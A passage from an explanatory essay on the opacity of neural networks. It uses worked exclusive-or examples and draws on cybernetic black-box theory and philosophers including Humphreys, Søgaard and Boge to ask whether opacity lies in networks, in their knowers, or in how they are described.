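# Is the Opacity of Neural Networks a Property of the Technology or of Its Description?

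## What a neural network is and what it means to call one a black box

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that a computer evaluates in many simple steps, multiplying numbers, adding them up and passing the results to the next step. These networks recognise speech, read medical scans, translate between languages and write text. Engineers train them rather than program them line by line. During training, an algorithm runs through a large set of examples and adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs are close to the desired ones.

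People often call a neural network a black box. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) explains that this usually means we can see what goes into the model and what comes out, but not why it produces those outputs. Philosophers call this condition opacity, and they disagree with one another, and with computer scientists and sociologists, about where it comes from. The disagreement is odd because anyone with a copy of a network can print out every number in it.

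### A network small enough to work by hand

The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* describes the basic design as a chain of functions, f(x) = fₙ(fₙ₋₁(… f₂(f₁(x)))). Each function is a layer that takes in a list of numbers and produces another list, each entry of which is a unit. The last layer produces the network's output. The layers before it are called hidden layers, a name that can mislead in a discussion of opacity because it means only that their results are intermediate. The number of layers is the network's depth, which is where the term "deep learning" comes from.

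A typical unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, which sets how much that number counts and in which direction. It adds up the products and a constant called the bias, then applies an activation function to the sum. A popular choice is max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum z unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. The weights and biases together are the network's parameters, though people loosely call all of them weights.

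Here is a complete network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

- h1 = max(0, x1 + x2)
- h2 = max(0, x1 + x2 − 1)
- y = h1 − 2·h2

Everything is on view. Both inputs enter both hidden units with a weight of 1, the second hidden unit has a bias of −1, and the output adds h1 once and subtracts h2 twice. A reader can check each line and still have no idea what the thing is for. The easiest way to find out is to run it. If each input is either 0 or 1, there are four cases:

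| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise, a function logicians call "exclusive or". Knowing this makes the role of each part clear: h1 counts how many inputs are on, h2 comes on only when both are, and the output equals the count unless the count is two, in which case it is 0. This explanation describes nine numbers (six in the hidden layer and three at the output, including two biases of zero), and someone could recite all nine without working out the explanation.

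Swapping the two hidden units, so that h1 has the bias of −1 and the output weights are exchanged too, changes the list of numbers but not the output for any input, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Doubling the input weights and bias of the original h2 and halving its output weight also leaves the output unchanged, because max(0, 2x1 + 2x2 − 2) with a weight of −1 contributes exactly what max(0, x1 + x2 − 1) contributed with a weight of −2. Many different lists of weights therefore compute the same function, and a number's position in the list has no meaning of its own.

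The network fails without its activation function. Removing both max operations reduces the formula to y = 2 − x1 − x2, which is right in three cases but gives 2 instead of 0 when both inputs are 0. The max operations change a value only in that case, where h2 would otherwise be −1 instead of 0. No other choice of weights would fix the error, because without the max operations the network can only compute functions of the form a·x1 + b·x2 + c. Any such function gives the same total for the inputs (0,0) and (1,1) as for (0,1) and (1,0), whereas exclusive or needs totals of 0 and 2. In the exercise sheet *Asst 5 Deep Feed Forward Networks*, students compute the best such function by least squares and get one that outputs 0.5 for every input.

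### How training sets the weights

A person can set nine weights by hand. *Breaking Through*, a chapter of a university course on neural networks, points out that networks with a hidden layer could have solved the exclusive-or problem in 1969, but nobody had a broadly effective way to train them. Engineers now train networks with gradient descent, and the small network is enough to show one step of it.

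Suppose the output weight on h2 starts at −1 instead of −2. For the input (1,1) the network gives 2 − 1 = 1, but the target t is 0. A common measure of the error is (y − t)², which is 1 here. The derivative of this error with respect to the weight is 2·(y − t)·h2 = 2. Because the derivative is positive, raising the weight would increase the error, so the algorithm lowers it by the derivative times a small step size. With a step size of 0.1, the weight moves from −1 to −1.2, the output falls to 0.8, and the squared error falls to 0.64. The other three inputs do not change this weight, since h2 is 0 for each of them. If the other eight numbers stay fixed, each further step closes a fifth of the remaining gap to −2, and after twenty steps the weight is about −1.99.

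In real training, all the weights change at once. An algorithm called backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus backwards through the layers to compute the derivative for every weight, however deep in the network. Developers choose the design, the learning algorithm and the training examples. As the philosopher Zednik (2019) stresses in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, they do not normally choose the values of the weights, so they do not wholly determine how the network solves its problem. Training can move a weight towards −2 without anyone having thought of "counting" or "cancelling".

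A network's size also makes it harder to understand. A modest network for reading digits might take in a 28-by-28-pixel image, pass it through 100 hidden units and give a score for each of the ten digits. It has 79,510 weights and biases, and one could reorder its hidden units in about 10¹⁵⁸ ways without changing any output. The large models behind today's chatbots have billions of weights, often many more. Their developers can inspect every weight, run the network on any input and record every intermediate result. Yet Zednik observes that developers are often the first to ask for further explanation, either to show that the system does what it should or to repair it when it does not.

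The makers of a neural network have every number in it and still say that they do not understand it. They could open a sealed machine to see how it works, but a neural network's internals are already open to them. Zednik adds that trained networks often represent abstract properties of their data that do not map neatly onto single weights, in which case knowing each weight would not provide the understanding people want. "Black box" therefore cannot mean the same thing for a neural network as it did for the engineers who first used the phrase.

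### The sealed box of the engineers

The technical sense of *black box* comes from electronics and has little to do with aircraft flight recorders. The word-history site Wordorigins traces the phrase to wartime equipment that was black in colour and secret in its workings. It also quotes a 1949 article in the *Bell System Technical Journal* that treats the transistor as a black box, which engineers can characterise by electrical measurements at its terminals without, in principle, needing the physics inside. Bell's own laboratories had invented the transistor shortly before, and ignoring its physics was a convenience that did not require being ignorant of it.

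In the 1950s and 1960s the idea of the black box spread through cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. *Building the Black Box* (Petrick, 2020) shows that cyberneticians took it from electronic engineers and applied it widely, from abstract diagrams of inputs and outputs to digital representations of the human brain. The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby devoted a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) to it. In his version of the problem, an engineer is given a sealed box with input and output terminals and has to work out what he can about its contents. Ashby gave the practical example of someone who had to decide, without opening it, whether a secret bomb-sight that had gone wrong was worth repairing. The only evidence in such a case is a record of the box's input and output states over time, and all anyone can learn about the box is some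 rearrangement of that record.

Ashby then showed that the record of a machine's behaviour does not determine its mechanism. He compared a heavy wheel that turns on a spring against the drag of a liquid with an electrical circuit that has an inductance, a resistance and a capacitance. With suitable values, both obey the same equation, a·z″ + b·z′ + c·z = w, where w is the input and z the output. If we cover the middle of each machine, the two are, in Ashby's words, "indistinguishable throughout an infinite number of tests" (quoted in Nizami, 2020, *Glanville's 'Black Box'*).

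Neural networks make the point easy to check. A second network also computes exclusive or: g1 = max(0, x1 − x2), g2 = max(0, x2 − x1), y = g1 + g2. It gives the same four answers as the first, but it measures the difference between the inputs instead of counting. Someone who tested only zeros and ones could not tell the networks apart. On the input (½, ½), however, the counting network outputs 1 and the comparing network outputs 0. An investigator can therefore distinguish these networks by testing them, unlike Ashby's wheel and circuit, but has to think of trying inputs other than zeros and ones.

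An investigator who has a neural network's weights can look inside it, and in this respect the network is unlike Ashby's box. The mathematician Edward Moore, who wrote on sequential machines in the same year as Ashby's book, did not allow his imaginary experimenter to open the machine, a restriction that Nizami reports he called somewhat artificial. The developer of a neural network faces no such restriction. Ashby himself, though, thought that an object with visible parts could still be a black box. He wrote that we suppose a bicycle is not a black box because we can see every link between pedal and wheel, but we do not see the forces between the atoms that hold the metal together, and a child learns to ride without seeing them.

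Wiener (1948) introduced the contrasting term "white box" in a preface added to the second edition of *Cybernetics* in 1961. By a black box he meant a device, such as a circuit with two input and two output terminals, that performs a definite operation on its input, although we do not necessarily know the structure that performs it. A white box is a similar circuit built to a definite plan to secure a chosen relation between input and output. Wiener described a method for combining white boxes to imitate a black box. The same random electrical noise is fed into the black box and into a set of white boxes whose outputs are statistically independent. The black box's output is multiplied by that of each white box, and the product is averaged over time. Each average gives the amount of that white box needed in the combination. Wiener noted that the resulting combination behaves like the black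 box, even though its internal structure "may be vastly different". He described this as a kind of learning, and it resembles the training of a neural network because both procedures adjust numbers until one system's outputs match a target.

A trained neural network does not fit either of Wiener's definitions well. We have all the information about its structure that we lack for a black box, but no one built the relation between its inputs and outputs according to a plan, as they would for a white box.

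The Argentine philosopher Mario Bunge generalised the idea in "A General Black Box Theory" (1963), in which only the box's behaviour matters, not its constitution or structure. Ranulph Glanville, an architect and cybernetician, went further. "Our Black Box is not a physical object, but a concept", he wrote in a passage that Nizami quotes. For Glanville, an observer introduces the Box to account for a change between input and output, and no one can open it because it has no inside. Nizami fairly objects that Glanville also gives the Box a mechanism, which is hard to reconcile with its having no inside. Glanville's claim makes good sense as a thesis about the phrase, since to call something a black box is to describe how an observer is dealing with it. It would be false if it meant that neural networks have nothing in them to examine.

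Glanville also doubted that a box turns white once an observer can predict it. *Darkening the Black Box* (Glanville, 2017) describes the whitening as an illusion, since consistent behaviour so far does not guarantee consistent behaviour later. A network with frozen weights and no random element will give the same output whenever it gets the same input, but it may behave unexpectedly on inputs that nobody has tried, like (½, ½) above.

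Current usage conflates two senses of "black box." Doboszewski and Elder cite the philosopher Helen Meskhidze's distinction between a black box as an opaque object and black boxing as a method, in which researchers deliberately ignore details that do not matter for their purpose. The Bell engineers were using the method, while developers who ask for explanations of a neural network are complaining about an opaque object. It helps to reserve "black box" for a system that someone treats only through its inputs and outputs, whether or not anyone could know its inner workings, and "opacity" for the condition of a system whose workings someone cannot understand.

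### Secrecy, lack of skill, and mismatch

People fail to understand algorithms for reasons that have nothing to do with neural networks as such. Jenna Burrell, who studies the social side of computing, distinguished three of these reasons in *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016), and much of the later literature starts from her distinction.

An algorithm can be a black box because a company or state keeps it secret. The usual example is COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Doboszewski and Elder cite work by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, according to which COMPAS is a black box because it is proprietary, and its documentation suggests that it is not too complicated to follow. An algorithm can also be a black box to most people because they aren't trained to read code. In principle, disclosure would deal with the first problem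 and education with the second.

Neither remedy removes Burrell's remaining kind of opacity. It comes from a mismatch between how machine learning works, by optimising over many dimensions at once, and how people reason and interpret things. She illustrates this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits, showing the weights that lead into its hidden units as pictures of light and dark pixels. A person explaining how to tell a 3 from an 8 would talk about open curves and closed loops. But the network had not divided its task into steps such as finding a horizontal bar or a closed oval, and the pictures showed no pattern that a viewer would recognise as part of a digit.

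This is one small network and one way of drawing its weights, so another way of looking at the network might reveal intelligible parts. But the example does show that the mismatch can appear in a network that a competent reader can inspect in full. The debate about neural networks concerns this kind of opacity, which remains when the code is public and the reader is an expert. Doboszewski and Elder likewise restrict themselves to opacity that arises from the complexity of the computation and affects all users equally.

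### Humphreys's definitions

The most influential definition of opacity predates the present generation of neural networks and comes from the American philosopher Paul Humphreys's work on computer simulation in science. According to a March 2026 post on the academic blog Crooked Timber, Humphreys noticed about thirty years ago that questions about inscrutable neural networks resembled questions about Monte Carlo simulations, which calculate by drawing large numbers of random samples. Physicists used some of these simulations even though they could not follow them step by step.

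Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, gives two definitions, a weaker and a stronger:

- A process is *epistemically opaque* to an agent X at a time t if and only if X is at that time ignorant of at least one of its epistemically relevant elements.
- It is *essentially epistemically opaque* to X if and only if X, being the kind of agent it is, cannot come to know every such element.

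The weaker definition is relative to a time, so an agent can overcome the opacity it describes through study. A student may find the small network opaque until she works through its four cases. Under the stronger definition, an agent's nature makes the opacity impossible to overcome. Humphreys holds that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque to us, because they are so fast and complex that no person or group could in practice reproduce or understand them. As Zednik reads him, this impossibility comes from limits of time, money and computing power rather than from logic, so better methods of analysis might make fewer things impossible.

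Neither definition specifies what counts as an "epistemically relevant element." Humphreys says only that it depends on the kind of process, and gives the example of a mathematical proof, where one reader needs a step that another finds too trivial to mention. If the relevant elements of the exclusive-or network are its nine numbers and the operations on them, then anyone who has read the three formulas knows them all, and the network was never opaque. If they also include the fact that h2 comes on only when both inputs do, a reader of the formulas may still not know them all. On the first reading, a large network is opaque because it has too many steps for anyone to follow, while the second allows that a person could follow every step and still not understand. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who says that a computer tracking every molecule in a glass of water would produce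 a mountain of tape, in which one would still have to find the properties of interest, such as turbulence or temperature.

### Where the opacity might lie

Writers give four answers to the question of where a neural network's opacity lies. Some place it in the network itself and in the training that produced it, as Anders Søgaard does in his analysis of which features of a network make it opaque. If they are right, a large network remains opaque to every expert who examines it, and anyone who wants transparency has to build something else.

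Others, following the "to X" in Humphreys's definitions, treat opacity as a relation between a system and a knower. On this view, a network is not opaque in itself, just as a book in Finnish is not unreadable in itself. The same weights could be opaque to one investigator and clear to another with better tools, more time or a different purpose.

The opacity could also come from the description. For inputs of 0 and 1, the small network can be accurately described as "nine numbers and three formulas" or as "exclusive or", but only the second description lets most people see at once what the network does. On this view, large networks seem opaque because people describe them weight by weight or in borrowed words that do not fit, and a better vocabulary would solve the problem.

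The fourth answer comes from the sociology of science. The French sociologist Bruno Latour used the word "blackboxing" for the process by which people come to treat a working device as a single closed unit and lose sight of the work behind it. Success can turn any technology into a black box in this sense, including a projector, a transistor or a language model, whether or not anyone could follow the mathematics inside.

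## The view that opacity comes from the network and its training

If a neural network's opacity lies in the network, some feature of the network must cause it, and researchers should be able to find out which. The answer also matters to engineers, because converting a network to two-valued weights, for instance, will not make it clearer if continuous weights were never the problem. Søgaard (2024) gives the most careful version of the view that opacity has technical sources in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, which examines five possible causes.

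### Søgaard's test

Søgaard distinguishes two kinds of opacity. A network has prediction opacity (he calls it "inference-opacity") if experts cannot explain, on inspection, why in general it gives a particular output for a particular input. It has training opacity if they cannot explain, on inspection, how in general its training data led to its weights. He compares these with two ways a doctor can justify a diagnosis of cancer, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray or by saying that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer.

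Nearly all deep networks share five properties, and someone has blamed each of them for opacity:

- **Size:** the network has a very large number of parameters.
- **Continuity:** it passes on continuous values, not discrete symbols.
- **Nonlinearity:** no straight line or flat plane separates the inputs it treats differently.
- **Instrumentality:** its parameters have no defined meaning.
- **Incrementality:** it learns from small random batches of data, one after another, and their order can affect the result.

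To test whether one of these properties causes opacity, Søgaard adds it to a transparent model. If the model becomes opaque, the property is sufficient for opacity. Removing the property from an opaque network is a poor test, because another property may keep the network opaque. In Søgaard's analogy, a book on a difficult topic stays hard to read after an editor shortens its sentences.

He uses decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers as examples of transparent models. A decision tree is a set of nested if-else rules learned from data. His example puts red cylinders and blue boxes in class 1, and red boxes and blue cylinders in class 0. (This is exclusive or again, if blue and cylindrical each count as 1.) A naive Bayes classifier works from how often each feature occurs in each class. Suppose half of all objects belong to class 1, and that 90% of the objects in class 1 are boxes, compared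 with 50% in class 0. A box then belongs to class 1 with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.25), or about 0.64, and a cylinder with probability 0.05/(0.05 + 0.25), or about 0.17, so the model puts boxes in class 1 and cylinders in class 0. Anyone can work out both models by hand, and the order of the data makes no difference.

Søgaard's results are as follows:

| Property added | Enough for prediction opacity? | Enough for training opacity? |
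|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Instrumentality | No | No |
| Incrementality | No | Yes, unless every order leads to the same model |

### Size

Søgaard argues that a naive Bayes model with a million parameters is not transparent, though he expects many machine learning researchers to say it is, since a patient reader could go through its probabilities one at a time. His example is a model that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. For a 50-word review, the explanation might be that four positive words outweighed two negative ones, and for a 100-word review that eight outweighed four. As the reviews get longer, the number of words that matter eventually exceeds what anyone can hold in short-term memory. Some problems can be solved with a few words, but many cannot. A reader would be equally unable to follow a decision tree with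 a million nested conditions.

However, size does not produce training opacity. Each probability in a huge naive Bayes model still comes from a simple count, so an expert can use the data to explain any one of them, even if nobody can take in all of them.

The argument about size needs a qualification. A model that adds up a million inputs, each with a weight of 1, has a million parameters and a one-line explanation. What defeats the reader is a large number of parameters with no shorter description that is accurate enough. Søgaard's remark about short solutions points this way, and so does his remedy, which is to approximate the large model with a small one. The approximation should minimise

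(disagreement with the original model's outputs) + λ × (number of non-zero parameters),

where λ sets how much simplicity matters relative to accuracy. He compares this to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*: a half-page summary has to leave out more than a full-page one. Engineers can sometimes remove 19 of every 20 weights with only a small drop in performance, but a network with a million weights would still have 50,000 left.

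### Continuity, nonlinearity and parameters without meaning

Continuity is the easiest candidate to rule out as the source of opacity. Small naive Bayes models use continuous probabilities and are still easy to understand, as is a decision tree that tests whether someone is above a certain height and age.

Nonlinearity sounds more serious, but the usual activation functions are simple. Søgaard compares them to a simple tax system, in which the rule changes once income passes a threshold. To show that two such steps in a row are still easy to follow, he gives this example:

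- f(x) = 3x + 4 if x > 30, otherwise f(x) = x
- g(x) = 4f(x) + 3 if f(x) > 15, otherwise g(x) = x

If x is 15 or less, neither condition holds and the result is x. If x is above 15 but no more than 30, f(x) is still x, and the result is 4x + 3. If x is above 30, then f(x) = 3x + 4, which is more than 94, and the result is 4(3x + 4) + 3 = 12x + 19. Inputs of 10, 20 and 40 therefore give 10, 83 and 499.

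These steps differ slightly from the max(0, z) of a real network, which cannot jump as f does from 30 to about 94 when x passes 30. But the example still holds, because a short chain of real max operations also divides the inputs into a few ranges with a simple rule for each. A long chain would be harder to follow, and Søgaard counts its length as a matter of size.

He also uses the test against the philosopher John Zerilli, who holds that a linear model remains intelligible even when it is too large to take in at once, because its linearity lets a person inspect it piece by piece. Søgaard's counterexample adds a rule to the naive Bayes model that outputs "confident" if the probability of class 1 is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. The rule is nonlinear, since very high and very low probabilities give the same output. Yet anyone can see that it will output "confident"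 for cylinders, at 0.17, and "not confident" for boxes, at 0.64.

Instrumentality is the complaint that hidden units do not stand for anything. Søgaard replies that a hidden unit is a compound of other variables, and that people use compounds all the time. Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is volume times density. A small decision tree with a node for mass would still be transparent. The example favors Søgaard's argument because physicists already have the concept of mass, whereas a hidden unit may combine its inputs in a way that nobody has a word for. Still, when there are only two or three inputs, a reader can state the combination, which is all Søgaard's definition requires.

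### Order-sensitive training

The order of the training data can matter even in a model with a single weight. Suppose the model is y = w·x, with w starting at 0, and two training examples have the same input, x = 1, but different targets, 1 and 0. With a step size of 0.25, gradient descent on the squared error moves w halfway towards the target of each example in turn. If the example with target 1 comes first, w goes from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.25. In the other order, w stays at 0 and then goes to 0.5. A naive Bayes model would count one example of each kind and end up the same in either order.

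Søgaard concludes that even a network with two weights has training opacity, because thousands or millions of examples may have adjusted each weight, in a random order that nobody recorded. Training opacity is independent of prediction opacity, because a random draw could produce exactly the same weights without any training, and the two networks would be equally easy or hard to understand. Two networks with different initial weights are also influenced by different examples, even if they see the same data in the same order, since how much an example changes a network depends on how wrong the network currently is about it. This is partly why methods that trace a prediction back to influential training examples are unreliable. The exception in the table covers algorithms such as ID5R, which builds a decision tree one example at a time but always arrives at the same tree.

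Better record-keeping would remove some of this opacity. If engineers save the initial weights and the order of the data, they can in principle retrace every step of training. But the record is enormous, because each weight's update can depend on every other weight. Søgaard counts at least m × n² interactions to summarise for a network with n weights trained on m batches. For the digit-reading network with 79,510 weights, that is more than six billion per batch. Once the history is available, training opacity also becomes largely a problem of size.

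*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) takes nearly the opposite view, that training is transparent and only the finished network is opaque, because students in a first machine learning course often write the training algorithm themselves. The disagreement is mostly about what needs explaining. A student who has programmed gradient descent knows the rule for every step, but not what network a million steps will produce. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) locates the problem in that outcome, arguing that a deep network is fully transparent as mathematics, but that we cannot know which algorithm it carries out because that algorithm developed during training.

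*The Opacity of Descent*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, emphasises this gap even more. Researchers choose a network's architecture and error measure using intuitions they can put into words, but they cannot foresee what kind of solution gradient descent will find, and they come to understand its features only afterwards. The paper therefore describes optimisation as essentially opaque, not merely technically complicated.

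### Whether the properties work together

Søgaard tests the properties one at a time, so opacity could still come from having all five at once. He replies first that many deep networks lack at least one of the five, since some leave out nonlinear activation functions and others use two-valued parameters. His second reply is that size, instrumentality and incrementality, which all the relevant networks have, are also found in other methods, including online random forests, which are collections of decision trees that learn from data as it arrives. Small online random forests are transparent, so instrumentality and incrementality do not produce prediction opacity even together.

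His other reply is that he has found no example in the literature of a small model with prediction opacity. He proposes, as a "bold empirical hypothesis", that there are none. He admits that he has no proof that size is the only sufficient source.

But even a small network can be hard to follow. The function t(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½) needs only two hidden units. As x goes from 0 to 1, t(x) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Applying t ten times in a row takes 20 hidden units and 60 parameters, and the graph of the final output is a zigzag of 1,024 straight segments, whereas 20 such units in a single layer could produce at most 21. An input of 0.300 gives 0.8, while 0.301 gives 0.224.

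An expert can trace any input through the ten steps and describe the whole network as one fold repeated ten times, so this is not a clear counterexample to Søgaard's hypothesis. But it shows that parameter count is a poor measure of how hard a network is to follow. Søgaard himself notes that some designs need a million parameters to express what others express in a thousand.

Nonlinearity also makes a large model harder to explain. In a linear model, switching on an input always changes the output by the same amount, so a complete explanation is a list with one entry per input. In the exclusive-or network, switching on x1 raises the output by 1 if x2 is off and lowers it by 1 if x2 is on. Twenty on-off inputs have more than a million combinations, any of which might matter. Søgaard's test can show that nonlinearity is not sufficient for opacity, but not how much nonlinearity worsens the effect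 of size on opacity.

### What the network learned

The philosopher Florian Boge also distinguishes two kinds of opacity. *How-opacity* concerns how a network changes its function in response to data. *What-opacity* concerns what the network learned, or which features of the data account for its success. Boge argues that researchers can reduce either one without reducing the other.

For example, Chang and colleagues (2018) studied networks that looked for a hypothetical particle in physics data. They removed information about one physical quantity at a time and measured how much performance dropped. In one version of the task, removing information about the particle's mass left the network unable to find it. In another, the network retained some ability until they also removed information about the angles at which particles emerged. They learned which quantities the network relied on without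 studying how its weights had changed. Conversely, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) tracked how much information each layer carried about the input and the desired output during training, which they could do regardless of what the data represented.

Boge contrasts networks with computer simulations. Scientists usually build a simulation from a description of what they want to study, so they begin with an idea of what the simulation's parts stand for. With a network, they have to work out afterwards what it learned from the data. Boge claims that what-opacity is unique to deep networks.

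Søgaard replies that nothing about the opacity of deep networks is unique to them. Researchers commonly attribute prediction opacity to other methods too, such as stacked ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models. He grants that what-opacity may differ subtly from prediction opacity, in which case his examples are not conclusive. But the contrast with simulations does not support Boge's claim either. Other machine learning methods also find patterns in data that nobody specified in advance, and it is hard to see why the question of what a model has learned should arise only for neural networks.

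### Training as a complex system

In *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, Stein and Raidl (2026) compare training with complex systems in nature to explain why we can know the training rule and still know so little about the result. They treat training as a dynamical system, which consists of a set of possible states and a rule that takes each state to the next. The state is the full list of weights, the rule is the weight update, and the training data serve as the environment.

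Their term "learning opacity" is wider than Søgaard's training opacity. It covers any lack of understanding of how the weights behave during training, including phenomena that surprised the people who design networks. One of these is *benign overfitting*: a network fits its training examples perfectly, errors and all, and still does well on new ones, although traditional statistics would lead one to expect poor predictions from a model that has fitted noise. Another is *grokking*, which Power and colleagues reported in 2022 in small networks learning arithmetic-like tasks. The network gets its training examples right but fails on new ones, and only after much more training, with little sign of progress, does it start to get the new ones right as well. (Researchers have since reverse-engineered a network that learns addition in this way.)

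Stein and Raidl identify three properties that training shares with complex natural systems: sensitivity to the starting point, feedback, and sensitivity to the environment.

Stein and Raidl illustrate sensitivity to the starting point with a formula from population biology, xₙ₊₁ = 4xₙ(1 − xₙ). A starting value of 0.51 leads to about 0.530 after ten steps, and 0.52 leads to about 0.996. In nature, this sensitivity ruins predictions because nobody can measure the starting point exactly. Researchers who train networks know every initial weight but, according to Stein and Raidl, lack "pragmatic understanding", which includes the ability to anticipate roughly what will happen without doing the exact calculation.

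The evidence comes from comparing ways of choosing the initial weights. He et al. (2015) found that a network trained successfully with one method but failed to train with another, although the methods differed in only one parameter of the random distribution that supplied the weights. Glorot and Bengio (2010) found differences in test error of up to 12 percentage points between methods. Changing the whole distribution, as these experiments did, is a bigger step than moving one starting value from 0.51 to 0.52, and Stein and Raidl acknowledge that it is debatable whether it counts as a "small" change.

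Feedback arises because each weight's update depends on the current values of the other weights and then affects their next updates. Stein and Raidl compare this with predators and prey, where each hunt changes the populations, which affect the next hunt. They suggest that feedback may be why researchers struggle to find a usable formula for the path of the weights in a realistic network. Researchers have to generalise from experiments instead, and they may design experiments that favour the result they want, define their concepts badly, or use statistical tests whose assumptions do not hold. Some published findings about networks have failed to replicate.

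The training data also make the outcome harder to predict. Koh and Liang (2017) changed one training image imperceptibly, and the retrained network gave different answers on 16 of 30 test images. The order of the data also matters. Bengio and colleagues (2009) trained networks to recognise shapes and found that performance on new images depended on whether, and for how long, the networks were first trained on simple examples such as squares and circles. In natural science, sensitivity to the environment also makes it harder to find explanations that cover many cases. Stein and Raidl leave open whether this happens with neural networks, because they know of no studies that test whether explanations of training still hold when the data change.

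Removing any of these properties would fundamentally change how networks learn. A network unaffected by its data, for instance, could not learn from them. Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible. They attribute learning opacity to the structure of machine learning rather than to a lack of access or cognitive limits.

These properties do not by themselves make training opaque. Nobody can follow the molecules in Weinberg's glass of water either, yet physicists understand its temperature. Stein and Raidl themselves suggest that researchers might make progress by finding the right level of detail for describing training.

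### Theories that predict training

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that this is already happening. They say the main obstacle to a theory is complexity, not opacity, because nothing about the learning process is hidden.

Their best evidence concerns the *edge of stability*, which both Stein and Raidl and *The Opacity of Descent* mention as a puzzle of training. Suppose that near its minimum the error is ½·a·w², where a measures how sharply the error curves. The derivative is a·w, so a training step of size η multiplies w by 1 − ηa. If η is 0.1 and a is 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, and w approaches the minimum while overshooting it each time. If a is 25, the multiplier is −1.5, and w swings further away with every step. With this η, w stops converging once a reaches 2/η, which is 20.

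Cohen and colleagues (2021) found that when they used the whole training set for every step, the curvature in the sharpest direction typically rose to about 2/η and stayed there, while the network went on learning. This was surprising because one might expect training to fail whenever the curvature reaches this boundary. Later work explained why the curvature stops rising. The error of a real network does not follow the simple formula exactly, and when the weights start to swing, the swings push the network towards a region where the curvature is lower. Equations that include this effect closely predict the path of the weights in experiments. Researchers still cannot explain quantitatively why the curvature rises in realistic networks. Even so, the phenomenon became largely predictable within a few years, so we should be cautious about inferring from a network's surprising behaviour that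 it is essentially opaque.

Theory also helps engineers choose the initial weights, which Stein and Raidl say is often done by guessing. A sum of n independent random terms typically grows in proportion to √n, so engineers can keep a unit's input at a reasonable size by shrinking the initial weights in proportion to 1/√n. With a more recent method, the maximal update parameterization, they adjust the training settings as a network gets wider, so they can find a good learning rate on a small network and reuse it on a large one. Simon and colleagues also point to scaling laws, according to which a network's error on new data falls along a predictable curve as its size, its data and the computing power used in training increase. No theory yet lets researchers reliably work out in advance how steep that curve will be.

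Most of these successes concern overall quantities. Simon and colleagues think that a theory tracking individual weights in a practical network is all but hopeless, and to that extent they agree with Stein and Raidl. Some of the networks that theorists can solve exactly are also unrealistic. In one important case, the hidden units hardly change during training, so the theory does not explain how real networks learn new features.

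A theory of training may also do little to reduce prediction opacity. The forum post *Deep neural networks are not opaque* presents a textbook by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin as an answer to the complaint that nobody can read a network's weights. The textbook describes networks using a few large-scale quantities instead of individual weights, much as physicists describe gases. A commenter imagined the language model GPT-3 stating that Geneva is the capital of Switzerland, and asked whether anyone could tell from its weights if it contained the right answer despite giving a wrong one. The commenter could not see how the theory would help, and the poster conceded that the commenter might be right. Simon and colleagues similarly expect their theory to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own.

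### How much of the opacity belongs to the network

The number of weights in a network is a property of the network, but prediction opacity, as Søgaard defines it, also depends on what expert humans can say after inspecting the network. In his film-review example, the model's size makes it opaque only because human short-term memory is limited, so the same model would be transparent to a reader with a large enough memory.

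The words "on inspection" are also vague, because the definition doesn't limit how long an inspection may take. Søgaard accepts much of this. He writes that deep networks are in a sense not opaque at all, and that they simply perform too many computations for a person to grasp.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) therefore overstates his view by citing him for the claim that any system based on neural networks is opaque both in principle and in practice. By his test, a small network may have no prediction opacity.

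Stein and Raidl deny that learning opacity is a matter of cognitive limits, but this is hard to maintain given their idea of pragmatic understanding, which concerns what a scientist can anticipate without exact calculation. A being that could run a whole training process in its head as easily as we add two numbers could anticipate the result, even though the sensitivity and the feedback would be unchanged.

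In *Deep opacity in AI*, Müller (2025) distinguishes "deep" opacity from two milder kinds. Opacity is "shallow" when, for example, a bank's customer does not know why a system refused a credit card but the bank could find out. It is "standard" when the experts do not know either, and "deep" when even the best expert cannot possibly know what a system might do. Müller's examples of deep opacity concern what people could learn from a set of data. For instance, nobody who releases anonymous medical records can be sure that they will stay anonymous, because someone may later invent a better method of analysis or combine the records with another data set.

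This is not specifically about neural networks, although it sounds like the strongest support for the view that opacity is built into the technology. A spreadsheet of medical records could have deep opacity before anyone trained a model on it. Deep opacity can also sometimes be remedied. Müller describes differential privacy, which adds carefully measured random noise to the answers a database gives, so that no method of analysis can recover an individual's data from them. He also says that he is treating opacity as a property of the relation between a person and a system.

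## The view that opacity is a relation between a system and a knower

People who treat opacity as a relation think that "this network is opaque" is incomplete, just as "this suitcase is too heavy" is incomplete without saying who has to carry it and how far. Humphreys's definition is already relational, because it describes a process as opaque to an agent X at a time t. Less obviously, it also makes opacity depend on the agent's purpose, because it concerns only the "epistemically relevant" elements of a process, and which elements are relevant depends on what someone wants to know them for.

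Specifying when a system is opaque can settle a dispute. Søgaard hypothesized that no small network has prediction opacity, whereas Boge, in *The Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Scientific Knowledge*, maintains that even in small networks it is not initially clear what the individual units do. These claims conflict only if we leave out the time, since a small network can be opaque at first and clear after some study.

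### One loan network and the people around it

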